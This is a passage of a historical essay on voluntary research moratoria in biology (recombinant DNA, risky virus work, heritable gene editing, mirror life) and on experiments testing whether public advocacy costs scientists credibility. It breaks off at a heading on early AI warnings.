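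Franck came to doubt public appeals. In 1961, after the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba, Szilard asked members of the National Academy of Sciences to sign a petition condemning the government's policies. Only a sixth signed. Franck wrote to him that scientists tended to treat their scientific reputation as proof of political expertise. He warned that if they spoke as a group on matters outside their profession, they would endanger their influence on the questions they did understand. Szilard gave up petitions and in 1962 founded the Council for a Livable World, which raised money for Senate candidates who favoured arms control. He directed the money to the states with the fewest people, where Senate seats cost least to win.

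## Biologists who halted their own research, 1974 to 2026

In 1974, eleven American scientists asked their colleagues to postpone certain genetic experiments and promised to do the same. The physicists who called for restraint after 1945, by contrast, were asking governments to give up weapons.

The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms, such as a virus and a bacterium. If they put this DNA into a bacterium, the bacterium copies it whenever it divides and may make the proteins the DNA encodes.

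### Berg's doubts and the 1974 letter

In the early 1970s, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals. Robert Pollack, a researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, worried that the tumour genes could get into *E. coli*, the bacterium most laboratories use, which also lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had not planned to put the DNA into bacteria, but he could not be sure that he and his staff were safe, so he held off. He also knew that many of the people handling viruses were biochemists, who thought of viruses as chemicals and had never learned a microbiologist's precautions.

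Other laboratories moved quickly, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had given *E. coli* a gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline. They used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy's president turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. It included James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and David Baltimore, who would win a Nobel prize the next year. Others had already raised the problem, but Berg and his group were well enough known that every laboratory in the field would read what they wrote.

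Their letter appeared in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that such bacteria did not already carry;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

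In their 1974 letter "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules," Paul Berg and his colleagues asked scientists to think carefully before joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but did not ask them to defer such experiments. They wanted the NIH to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

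Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine says that everyone observed the halt. The library also calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Time's *DOOMSDAY* cited the physicists' secrecy of 1939 as a precedent, but those physicists withheld papers while continuing their experiments.

### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* puts attendance at 155, including 21 people from the press. On the last day the participants debated a draft statement section by section and voted on amendments by a show of hands.

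The scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The debate then shifted from whether to allow the research to which laboratory it needed. The published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), set out four levels of risk. Minimal-risk work needed only ordinary clinical laboratory precautions, such as wearing a lab coat and not eating at the bench. For low-risk work, researchers also had to stop sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth. For moderate risks, they had to wear gloves when handling infectious material and keep the laboratory at lower air pressure than its surroundings, so that air would flow inwards. High-risk work required air locks, changes of clothing and showers on the way out.

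The scientists relied even more on biological barriers, meaning bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory and plasmids that could not spread to other bacteria. Several people worked on designs for both in unscheduled workshops during the conference. The statement still ruled out some experiments for the time being, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes and cloning toxin genes. It recommended strict initial standards that could change as people learned more.

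In July 1976, the NIH issued guidelines that assigned each experiment a physical containment level from P1 to P4 and a biological containment level from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the lab. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH relaxed the rules. The halt shows that scientists can stop when asked, but it probably did not prevent a disaster.

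### Why the halt held

Only a few laboratories had mastered the technique in 1974. The NIH funded the vast majority of the projects, so researchers who ignored its guidelines risked losing their grants.

The letter also came from the people who had most to lose by it. Cohen and Boyer both signed, and the experiments it cites include unpublished ones by Boyer and two other signatories, David Hogness and Ronald Davis. Competitors therefore knew that their likeliest rivals had already agreed to wait, a reassurance that Joliot's group lacked in 1939.

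The halt covered two kinds of experiment and lasted seven months, until a meeting proposed in the letter. Afterwards, researchers could resume most work if they used a safer laboratory or a weaker strain. There was also little money at stake yet, since Boyer did not co-found Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique, until 1976.

Berg's reputation did not suffer. He shared the 1980 Nobel prize in chemistry for his work on recombinant DNA. Watson came to think the restrictions had been unnecessary and said so forcefully in public.

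### Who was not at Asilomar

Historians have been more critical of the Asilomar conference than molecular biologists have. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the American debate over genetic engineering, scholars tend to remember Asilomar for scientists regulating themselves and for strategic secrecy.

The organisers' own report supports part of this. They invited people chosen by the session chairmen, people who did or planned to do the research, and experts on its hazards, but did not seek official government representatives. Four of the five subject areas were technical, and the fifth covered ethics and law. The organisers left biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. They recorded everything but proposed that nobody copy or distribute the tapes. The participants did not discuss the draft statement's section on monitoring compliance, and the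 organisers dropped it from the final version. "Secrecy" is still too strong a word, because 21 journalists attended the meeting.

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held public hearings and stopped the riskier recombinant DNA work for several months while a board of residents studied it. The board reached much the same conclusion as the scientists had and let the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards, which the city made law in 1977. *A Controversy On Tape* quotes Rae Goodell, who has written on the episode, as judging that people largely saw the process as democratic and the outcome as reasonable.

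Keeping the agenda narrow probably helped the scientists agree in four days. It also left the harder questions about changing human genes without a forum when the technology arrived forty years later.

### Risky virus experiments

In 2011 two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. This is gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a microbe new properties, often to learn what a natural strain might do. Critics feared that an altered virus could escape or that terrorists could copy it. Flu researchers voluntarily halted such work in January 2012 and resumed it in 2013, after governments had tightened the safety rules. The new rules satisfied the researchers, but many of their critics still had concerns.

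The critics organised after a run of accidents at American government laboratories in 2014. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, brought together 18 people, including the Nobel laureate Richard Roberts, as the Cambridge Working Group (2014). They wrote that incidents with regulated microbes were happening more than twice a week in the United States. They wanted researchers to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic viruses until someone had assessed the risks and benefits objectively and quantitatively. They suggested "a modern version of the Asilomar process" as a starting point.

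Within weeks of the 2014 appeal, a rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that such research was essential and could be done safely. Its members argued that the comparison with Asilomar failed because, unlike recombinant DNA in 1975, work on dangerous microbes was already extensively regulated. They also said they were defending the reputation of microbiology. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*, the group included Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, the two scientists best known for the disputed work. In 1974, by contrast, the people doing the experiments had written the appeal themselves.

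*Disparate foundations of scientists' policy positions on contentious biomedical research* (Edelmann, Moody and Light, 2017) examined 378 signatories of the two statements, using 19,257 of their papers to identify their specialities and past collaborators. Virologists and immunologists tended to sign for Scientists for Science. The Cambridge group's supporters came from a wider mix of fields, including public health and evolutionary genetics. Their specialities poorly predicted which statement they signed after controlling for which one their past collaborators had signed.

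Edelmann and colleagues think that virologists trusted the safety measures more because they knew them better, while critics recruited one another through personal contacts. If critics did recruit one another, their signatures were less independent than their number suggests. But virologists also had more reason to protect their field, even if most of them did no gain-of-function work themselves. The study cannot show whether knowledge or loyalty explains the virologists' views, or whether collaborators changed anyone's mind.

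The signatures also don't reliably show what people wanted. Michael Imperiale, one of the original 18, signed the rival statement too. He and a co-author who had also signed the Cambridge group's statement said that neither had supported a moratorium, in remarks that appear in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022).

In October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers with existing grants or private money to pause voluntarily. The decision surprised many scientists, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*, though Lipsitch called it "really excellent news". The Cambridge group had given officials a demand they could adopt, but the accidents probably mattered more. The government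 cited the accidents in its announcement, as the critics had done earlier. Officials expected the pause to last less than a year, but it lasted until December 2017, when case-by-case review replaced it.

A much broader ban came after the Covid-19 pandemic, which some people blame on a laboratory. In 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a halt to funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) made the ban permanent policy that July. The government will not fund research that could significantly harm society by producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more transmissible or reviving an extinct one. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy does not ban privately funded experiments; that would take a new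 law.

Lipsitch had campaigned for stricter rules for more than a decade, but he was uneasy about these. In Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), he says the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks its purpose is to scare people away from all research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 projects the government had suspended since 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The critics of 2014 had asked for a careful weighing of risks and benefits, and politicians used the same worry to justify a cruder policy.

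### Heritable gene editing

By 2015, CRISPR, a method for cutting DNA at a chosen place, had made it practical to alter human embryos. Such changes pass to the person's descendants. In March 2015, Berg and Baltimore joined Jennifer Doudna, one of the method's inventors, and others in discouraging any attempt to make gene-edited children. That December, Baltimore chaired an international summit whose organisers said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed.

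In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Although most of the profession had accepted the statements of 2015, he was able to ignore them with only a well-known technique, willing couples and help from people who knew how to handle embryos.

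In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists in seven countries made a stronger demand. *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, by Lander, Baylis and colleagues, called on governments to commit voluntarily to a temporary ban on creating gene-edited children. The signatories included two more CRISPR pioneers, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, as well as Berg, 45 years after his first letter. They complained that later statements seemed to weaken the demand for broad agreement, and that nobody had set up a way to reach it. The ban would not cover laboratory research or treatments that alter only a patient's non-reproductive cells, as Getz and Dellaire (2019) explain in *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*, so the signatories were giving up very little of their own work.

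Doudna did not sign the call for a moratorium. According to Stem Cell Network NRW's *Call for Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing Published* (2019), she preferred to work through national academies on international standards. The World Health Organization had already set up its own committee in December 2018. No global moratorium followed, though many countries already had laws against heritable genome editing. The disagreement did neither side visible harm, and Doudna shared the 2020 Nobel prize in chemistry with Charpentier, who had signed.

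### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things use only one form of most of these molecules; their DNA, for example, is right-handed. A mirror bacterium, which nobody can build yet, would consist entirely of the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, warned against making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They feared that such a bacterium could escape much of the immune defence of people, animals and plants, because antibodies and other defences recognise molecules by their shape. Antibiotics might not work on it, and the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might leave it alone.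 A 299-page technical report, which The New York Times (2024) described, set out the argument in detail. The scientists recommended that research aimed at making mirror bacteria should "not be permitted" and that funders should refuse to support it, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary (quoted in GMWatch).

Some of the signatories had spent years working towards a mirror cell, as two of them wrote in Think Global Health. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been trying to make one and changed direction the year before the warning, according to Common Dreams, so the warning went against her own professional interest. Two other signatories, David Relman and Thomas Inglesby, were already known for raising such concerns because they had been among the original 18 members of the Cambridge Working Group.

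Funders and institutions responded quickly. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have ruled out paying for the creation of mirror life. Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning* names the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation as one of them, and reports that more than 150 experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025. That October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, with regulation of key technologies to follow. In March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that mirror life could pose a catastrophic threat and that the ability to make it was growing.

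The American policy of July 2026 bars federal money for creating mirror organisms, in a one-line footnote to its list of dangerous outcomes. The United States, the European Union and China had all previously funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. Huxiu reported in September 2026 that no government had yet banned such research by law.

Few people defend building a mirror organism, but *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) describes a dispute about where research should stop. Some biologists study mirror-image proteins, which could make good drugs because they seem to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune reactions. Others are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. Neither group wants to make mirror life, but somebody could eventually combine their methods to do it. The UN board considers the risk from mirror molecules low, which is a reason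 not to stop the drug research. Scientists also disagree about whether a ban makes sense now, when the danger is probably ten to thirty years away.

An early ban is less disruptive because few careers and no products depend on the work. For the same reason, the fact that nobody is known to be building a mirror organism is weak evidence that the halt will hold. The halt will be tested if the remaining steps become cheap. Unlike the halt of 1974, it has no planned end.

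### What the halts had in common

Voluntary halts held best when the people doing the experiments asked for them, as in 1974, with flu research in 2012 and, so far, with mirror life. The Cambridge Working Group demanded a halt to other researchers' experiments, and its demand took effect only when the government withheld money. But researchers who call for a halt to their own work are also likely to choose terms they find acceptable. The flu researchers stopped for a year, then resumed the same kind of experiment.

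A single holdout can defeat a voluntary agreement, as Joliot's group did in 1939 and He Jiankui did in 2018. Eminent scientists can persuade most of a profession, as they did in 2015, and still fail to persuade the one person who will break the agreement. A funder that many researchers depend on can restrain more of them, but not those who have their own money.

Four cases are too few to say which condition matters most, especially since all the conditions were present together in 1974. People who want a halt in other fields often cite these cases, as the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI did, but the cases differ a good deal in what researchers were asked to do and what the halts achieved.

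| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Risky virus research, 2014 | Heritable gene editing, 2015 and 2019 | Mirror life, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Leading practitioners | Mostly outside critics | CRISPR pioneers, other scientists and ethicists | 38 scientists, some working towards it |
| What they gave up | Two types of experiment, for seven months | Little of their own work | Little of their own work | A long-term research goal |
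| Who had to comply | A few laboratories | A small number of virus laboratories | Anyone with CRISPR and access to embryos | No known active groups; possibly many later |
| Commercial stake | Small at the time | Small | Small for edited children, large for the exempt treatments | None yet for organisms, some for mirror drugs |
| Result | Everyone complied; guidelines in 1976 | Funding pause until 2017; wider ban in 2026 | Births in 2018; no global moratorium | Funders withdrew; US funding ban in 2026 |
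| Callers' standing | Undamaged; Berg won a Nobel prize | Kept their posts; opposed by many virologists | No visible harm | No visible harm so far |

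## Atmospheric scientists as advocates, and tests of what advocacy costs

The biologists could halt risky experiments because they ran them. Atmospheric scientists who warned of dangers in the 1970s and 1980s had to persuade others to act, because companies and governments controlled the chemicals, weapons and fuels. A few became famous campaigners. Their colleagues argued for decades, mostly from anecdotes, about whether campaigning damaged scientists' credibility. Since 2014 researchers have tested the question in experiments.

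### Rowland and Molina on the ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, published a paper on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, and Molina and Rowland calculated that they would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react again, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer reaches the ground.

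Rowland and Molina soon called for a ban on CFCs in spray cans. Manufacturers replied that nobody had measured any loss of ozone, which was true at the time. A trade magazine published a suggestion that the Soviet KGB was behind the campaign. Rowland later recalled that chemistry departments rarely invited him to lecture for about ten years. But the National Academy of Sciences elected him in 1978, and in 1995 he and Molina shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen.

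The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, when the case still rested on theory and laboratory chemistry, so the scientists' warning deserves much of the credit. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which committed countries to cutting CFC production, had more causes. In 1985 British scientists reported that spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, began to support international limits in 1986, and it could expect to sell the substitutes. Scientific American credits scientists who spoke up with helping to build support for the treaty, which is fair as long as the discovery of the ozone hole is credited too.

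### Sagan and nuclear winter

Carl Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell University, was already famous for the television series *Cosmos* when he and four colleagues calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to freeze the interiors of continents. They called this effect nuclear winter. Their paper appeared in *Science* on 23 December 1983, but Sagan had described the results almost two months earlier in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, and at a public conference in Washington. Other scientists had reviewed the work at a private meeting that spring, but most of the profession heard the results before they could read the paper.

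The group's model left out winds and the heat stored in the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, closer to an autumn than a winter. Some later models again predict severe cooling after a large war, and scientists still disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough to stay up. Such revisions are normal for a first estimate, but these were more embarrassing because Sagan had already used the early numbers in public to argue for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said years later that the predictions of nuclear winter had spurred him to act, but this is a politician's recollection, and he had other reasons to want arms control.

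In January 1991 Sagan warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests in South Asia. Iraqi troops lit more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the Gulf, but most of it stayed low and did not damage Asia's harvests. Sagan later counted the warning among his mistakes. The failed forecast would also have hurt the reputation of a scientist who had never campaigned, though fewer people would have noticed it.

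The National Academy of Sciences refused Sagan membership in 1992. His career as a popular broadcaster is a more likely explanation than his advocacy, which people often blame although the evidence is weak. Opponents questioned whether his research was good enough, and supporters suspected jealousy of his fame. Harvard had turned him down for tenure in 1968, long before he campaigned about nuclear winter. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who campaigned alongside Sagan and helped write a companion paper on the biological effects, won election to the academy in 1985. The academy gave Sagan a medal for public service in 1994.

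### Hansen and the climate

James Hansen, director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a Senate committee on 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, that he was 99% confident the recent warming was not a chance fluctuation. He also said he had a high degree of confidence that the greenhouse effect was the cause. Many climate scientists expected warming but thought he had spoken too soon and with too much certainty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the research for governments, reached a cautious version of his conclusion in 1995. The National Academy of Sciences elected him in 1996.

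Hansen's activism came later. From 2009, police arrested him several times at protests against coal mining and an oil pipeline, and in 2013 he left NASA to campaign more freely. His testimony put global warming on front pages, but annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since he testified.

All three men kept or gained the highest honours of their profession, except that Sagan was never elected to the academy. But they were unusually able scientists, and nobody can know how their careers would have gone without the campaigning. Experiments can compare the reputations of scientists who campaign with those of scientists who don't, at least when the scientists are fictional.

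### Urging action on a danger

*Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017) reports an experiment that John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran in the summer of 2014. They showed 1,235 American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview. In the most neutral version, Wilson reported a recent finding, such as the level of carbon dioxide in the air. In others, he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, or called for action without saying what kind. In the two most specific versions, he called for a particular policy, either limiting carbon dioxide from coal power plants or building more nuclear plants.

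Wilson lost credibility only when he asked for nuclear plants, and Eos reports that the loss was slight. Asking for limits on coal plants is just as much advocacy, so Kotcher's team thought people were reacting to nuclear power and not to advocacy in general. Hansen has for years urged governments to build nuclear plants. Kotcher told The Scientist, in *The Science of Science Advocacy*, that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" for certain forms of advocacy.

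One of Kotcher's co-authors listed the limits of the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. Participants saw Wilson's posts advertising an interview but not the interview itself. He was an older white man, and advocacy may damage the credibility of a woman or a non-white scientist more. He never said anything openly partisan, and participants rated all six posts as more scientific than political. Conservatives found him less credible than others did, whether or not he advocated anything. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the study but warned, in a commentary quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), that it was not a "green light" to speak without thinking of the consequences.

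Later work also finds that a scientist's credibility depends partly on what they ask for. In *Controversy matters* (2017), some of the same researchers tested opinion articles by a climate scientist. The scientist was more credible when suggesting an education campaign than when giving information alone, but recommending regulation brought no such gain. Scimex's *Distrust in climate scientists comes from a minority* describes a 2024 review which concluded that general calls for action do not harm credibility, but support for a specific policy can if the policy is unpopular. However, Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland found in 2020 that people trusted climate scientists less after a message about the need to change either their own behaviour or public policy, according to *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*.

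### Joining a protest

Hansen went much further than posting on Facebook. Ronald Friedman, a psychologist at the University at Albany, gave 303 students an article, supposedly by an environmental scientist, about weakening winds making heatwaves worse. According to *Does climate activism undermine scientific credibility?* (Reynolds, 2024), the article had one of three endings: police had arrested the scientist for civil disobedience against fossil fuel companies, he did peaceful work such as raising money for climate causes, or he only urged others to take drastic action.

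The students found his research about equally credible in all three cases. They took the danger to human life most seriously when they read about his arrest, but they were no more willing to do anything about it themselves. The first of these effects fits the idea that a warning is more convincing when the speaker makes a sacrifice to give it. Most of the students were left-leaning or moderate, so this was a friendly audience.

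Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, ran a broader test. They showed 2,856 Americans a news story about a protest against offshore oil drilling, either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. In some versions only ordinary citizens took part, in some an environmental scientist endorsed the protest, and in some he joined it. Trust in environmental scientists in general was the same across these versions; the data were about 38 times as probable if the scientist's role made no difference as if it did. For trust in the scientist himself, the ratio was under two, which is very weak evidence, but if anything he was trusted slightly more when he joined the protest.

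The scientist's presence also did not reduce support for drilling, raise support for the activists or increase the share of a possible $100 prize that people offered to environmental groups. Some readers may have missed him. When asked to describe the coverage, only 29% of those who had read about the scientist mentioned him endorsing or joining the protest.

Friedman compared an arrested scientist with other scientists who also took a public stand, and Dablander and colleagues compared one who marched with one who only voiced support for the marchers. Neither included a scientist who did no advocacy, but *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) did. In its second experiment, 636 Americans each read about two environmental scientists. Police had arrested one for helping to block trains carrying fracked gas or plastic goods.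 The other taught classes, organised a lecture series and answered questions about climate change with evidence.

On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated the credibility of the arrested scientist's findings at 6.7 and the other scientist's at 8.2. They thought the protester was less expert and more hypocritical, and they trusted other scientists in the same field slightly less (5.1 versus 5.5 out of 7). They were also less inclined to save energy or buy greener products after reading about the protester. The arrested scientist scored about as well as the scientist in Friedman's earlier experiment, which probably missed the loss of credibility because it included no quieter scientist for comparison.

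Conventional activism damaged a scientist's reputation much less. In the first experiment, 491 people compared a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians with one who gave public lectures and talked to the media. They rated the activist's competence 5.4 out of 7 and the lecturer's 5.7, and agreed with the two about equally.

Thürmer and colleagues make a good case that civil disobedience harms a scientist's reputation, but they may overstate how much. Participants read about the protester and the quiet scientist one after the other, which invites comparison, and the description of the quiet scientist also praised his or her openness and use of evidence. Even the protester scored well above the middle of the scale. But the harm was greater among people who had little trust in science or did little for the environment, whom a campaigner most needs to convince.

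### Showing a party loyalty

Kotcher's team had deliberately kept party politics out of Wilson's posts, but Alabrese, Capozza and Garg included it in *Politicized Scientists* (2024), a University of Warwick working paper. They first examined the Twitter posts of 97,737 American academics from 2016 to 2022. About 44% had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of other American users.

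They then asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics who varied in seniority, university, field, gender and political leaning, with the leaning shown through posts based on real ones. People found politically neutral academics the most credible, and rated the others less credible the more strongly political their posts were. A second sample of 2,000 gave much the same results.

| Political posts | Credibility, compared with a neutral academic | Willingness to read the academic's opinions |
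|---|---|---|
| Moderately Democratic | 7% lower | 4.5% lower |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% lower | 10.7% lower |
| Moderately Republican | 9% lower | 8% lower |
| Strongly Republican | 39% lower | 42% lower |

These averages combine people who reacted very differently. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic-leaning academics about equally and Republican ones lower. Republicans preferred moderate Republicans and lost more confidence in Democratic academics than in strongly conservative ones. Taking a side therefore lowers confidence in an academic mostly among people on the other side.

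Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 135 journalists from several countries. The journalists rated Republican academics 33% less credible than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to include the Republicans' opinion articles in a newsletter. The differences for Democratic academics were 5% and 2%, too small to distinguish from zero, probably because many of the journalists were liberal. Journalists decide which scientists the public hears from, so their preferences could matter disproportionately.

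Seniority and a highly ranked university made an academic more credible, as the research on famous names would suggest, but politics affected the ratings more. That may be partly because a short profile of a stranger gives raters little else to judge. The experiment also measured only the downsides of political posts, while other researchers have found that academics who are active on Twitter get more citations.

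A real event, the March for Science, produced a similar split. Thousands of scientists and their supporters joined the march in April 2017, a few months after President Donald Trump took office. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey by the political scientist Matthew Motta, taken just before and after the march, in which liberals' attitudes to scientists became warmer and conservatives' became colder.

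Kotcher's result and the Warwick result are compatible, because Wilson asked for action on a danger, while the Warwick academics showed which political side they were on. But a scientist can't always warn of a danger without seeming to take a side. In a further test with economists, Alabrese and colleagues found that merely sharing research on a politically charged subject lowered an economist's credibility with Republicans when the findings did not suit them, and that adding a left-leaning signal lowered it further. Once a danger has become a party issue, as climate change has in the United States, some of the audience will hear any warning about it as partisan. A scientist whose subject is not yet a party issue has more to lose by bringing up party politics, which is a reason to keep remarks such as Geoffrey Hinton's about President Trump separate from warnings about AI.

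### Outside the United States

Most of these experiments used Americans, who are unusually divided over science. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, asked 996 Dutch adults to read a text by a fictional professor about replacing garden tiles with plants, which cools cities. Half read a neutral version, and half read one in which the professor told everyone to get rid of their tiles, wanted the government to encourage it and mentioned having removed his own.

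Readers rated the campaigning professor slightly more credible than the neutral one. All the average scores lay between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7, and the gain was mainly in how caring he seemed. Even though the subject was gardening, readers who worried little about climate change trusted him a bit less than the neutral professor. The campaigning version also didn't make readers with tiled gardens any keener to change them. His own garden may have helped his credibility, since Van Sebille and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which climate scientists lost a lot of credibility if they had large carbon footprints.

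*Consistent effects of science and scientist characteristics on public trust* (Younger-Khan, Weidmann and Oswald, 2024) reports a study of 8,441 people in ten countries, including China, Brazil, India, Turkey, Germany and the United States. Participants read short news items about invented discoveries in genetics, materials science, economics and education, some of which added that the scientist was outspoken about the issue in public and on social media. Participants thought the outspoken scientists very slightly more honest, by about 0.03 points on a four-point scale, and no less competent, although the researchers had expected outspokenness to lower trust.

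Both results come from uncontroversial subjects. Younger-Khan and colleagues deliberately avoided climate change and vaccines, and few people hold strong views about garden tiles. The results suggest that speaking out is harmless in itself, and that scientists lose trust when they take a side in an existing dispute.

In *Climate advocacy and activism by scientists*, Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research and concluded that the effects of advocacy depend on the advocate, the audience, the form of advocacy and the political setting. According to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*, they found no consistent evidence that advocacy strengthens or weakens credibility, trust or support for climate action, and the effects that do appear are modest. Several of the reviewers had run studies that the review covers, so they were partly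 assessing their own work, but the experiments support their conclusions.

### What colleagues think

These experiments all measured what the public or journalists think, but Rowland lost invitations from fellow chemists, and members of the academy voted against Sagan. For *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?* (Messling, Lu and van Eck, 2025), Lydia Messling interviewed 47 people in climate science in 2018, 27 in the United States and 20 in Britain. Forty-one were natural scientists, and the rest mainly helped scientists communicate.

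Atmospheric scientists argued both for and against advocacy, and some held both views. Those against it feared it would bias research or make it look biased. They also thought scientists abused their authority by speaking as experts outside their field, since the public can't tell where their expertise ends. Some had tried to speak only as citizens, but audiences still heard them as scientists. Those in favour said scientists had a duty to correct false claims about their work and to warn of harm, much as a doctor must tell a patient about cancer. They also pointed out that public money had paid for their research, and some had found that people took their silence as support for the other side.

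The interviewees worried most about losing the trust of other scientists, who review their papers and judge their research. One described a senior researcher publicly attacking him and his friends, though not by name, for seeking fame. Many of the younger interviewees wanted to do more but thought it safer to establish themselves first. Interviews can't show how often advocates suffer or whether the fear is exaggerated, though it may well be, at least about the public. Alabrese and colleagues asked 128 scientists to predict the effect of political posts, and the scientists expected a larger loss of credibility than the experiment had found. In a 2021 survey of about 900 people in the United States and Germany, at least 70% in each country wanted climate scientists to advocate specific policies.

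Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on scientists, such as sending reviewers the same paper attributed either to a campaigner or to a colleague who does not campaign. Nobel and academy elections are a poor substitute because they cover only people at the very top. A postdoctoral researcher who campaigned and then failed to find a job would not appear in any of this evidence.

### Invented scientists and real ones

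Dr Wilson had no reputation to lose when the experiment began. People encountered him for only a few minutes, and no manufacturer spent years attacking his work. He had made no forecasts that could fail, as Sagan's did over Kuwait. Damage to a real campaigner's reputation could build up over many statements, and the experiments would not detect it.

The surveys could also overstate the damage to a scientist's reputation. Someone who reads that an unknown scientist blocked a train knows almost nothing else about that person, and so judges them mainly on the arrest. Hansen had decades of research behind him when police first arrested him, and his 1988 testimony had held up well. In Hollander's terms, he had far more credit than a stranger in a survey.

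The experiments are also poor at measuring what an eminent advocate can achieve. They test whether one short text changes a reader's opinions or plans, and it seldom does. Rowland and Molina got their results by convincing an academy committee, keeping the subject in the news for years, and having the chemistry ready when the ozone hole appeared.

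## Warnings about AI from eminent scientists before ChatGPT, 1947 to 2022

Unlike Rowland and Molina, who wanted companies to stop making a specific gas, scientists who warned about intelligent machines before 2022 were mostly describing something nobody had built. For decades, most of their colleagues didn't think there was anything to study.

### Wiener and the machine that beat its programmer

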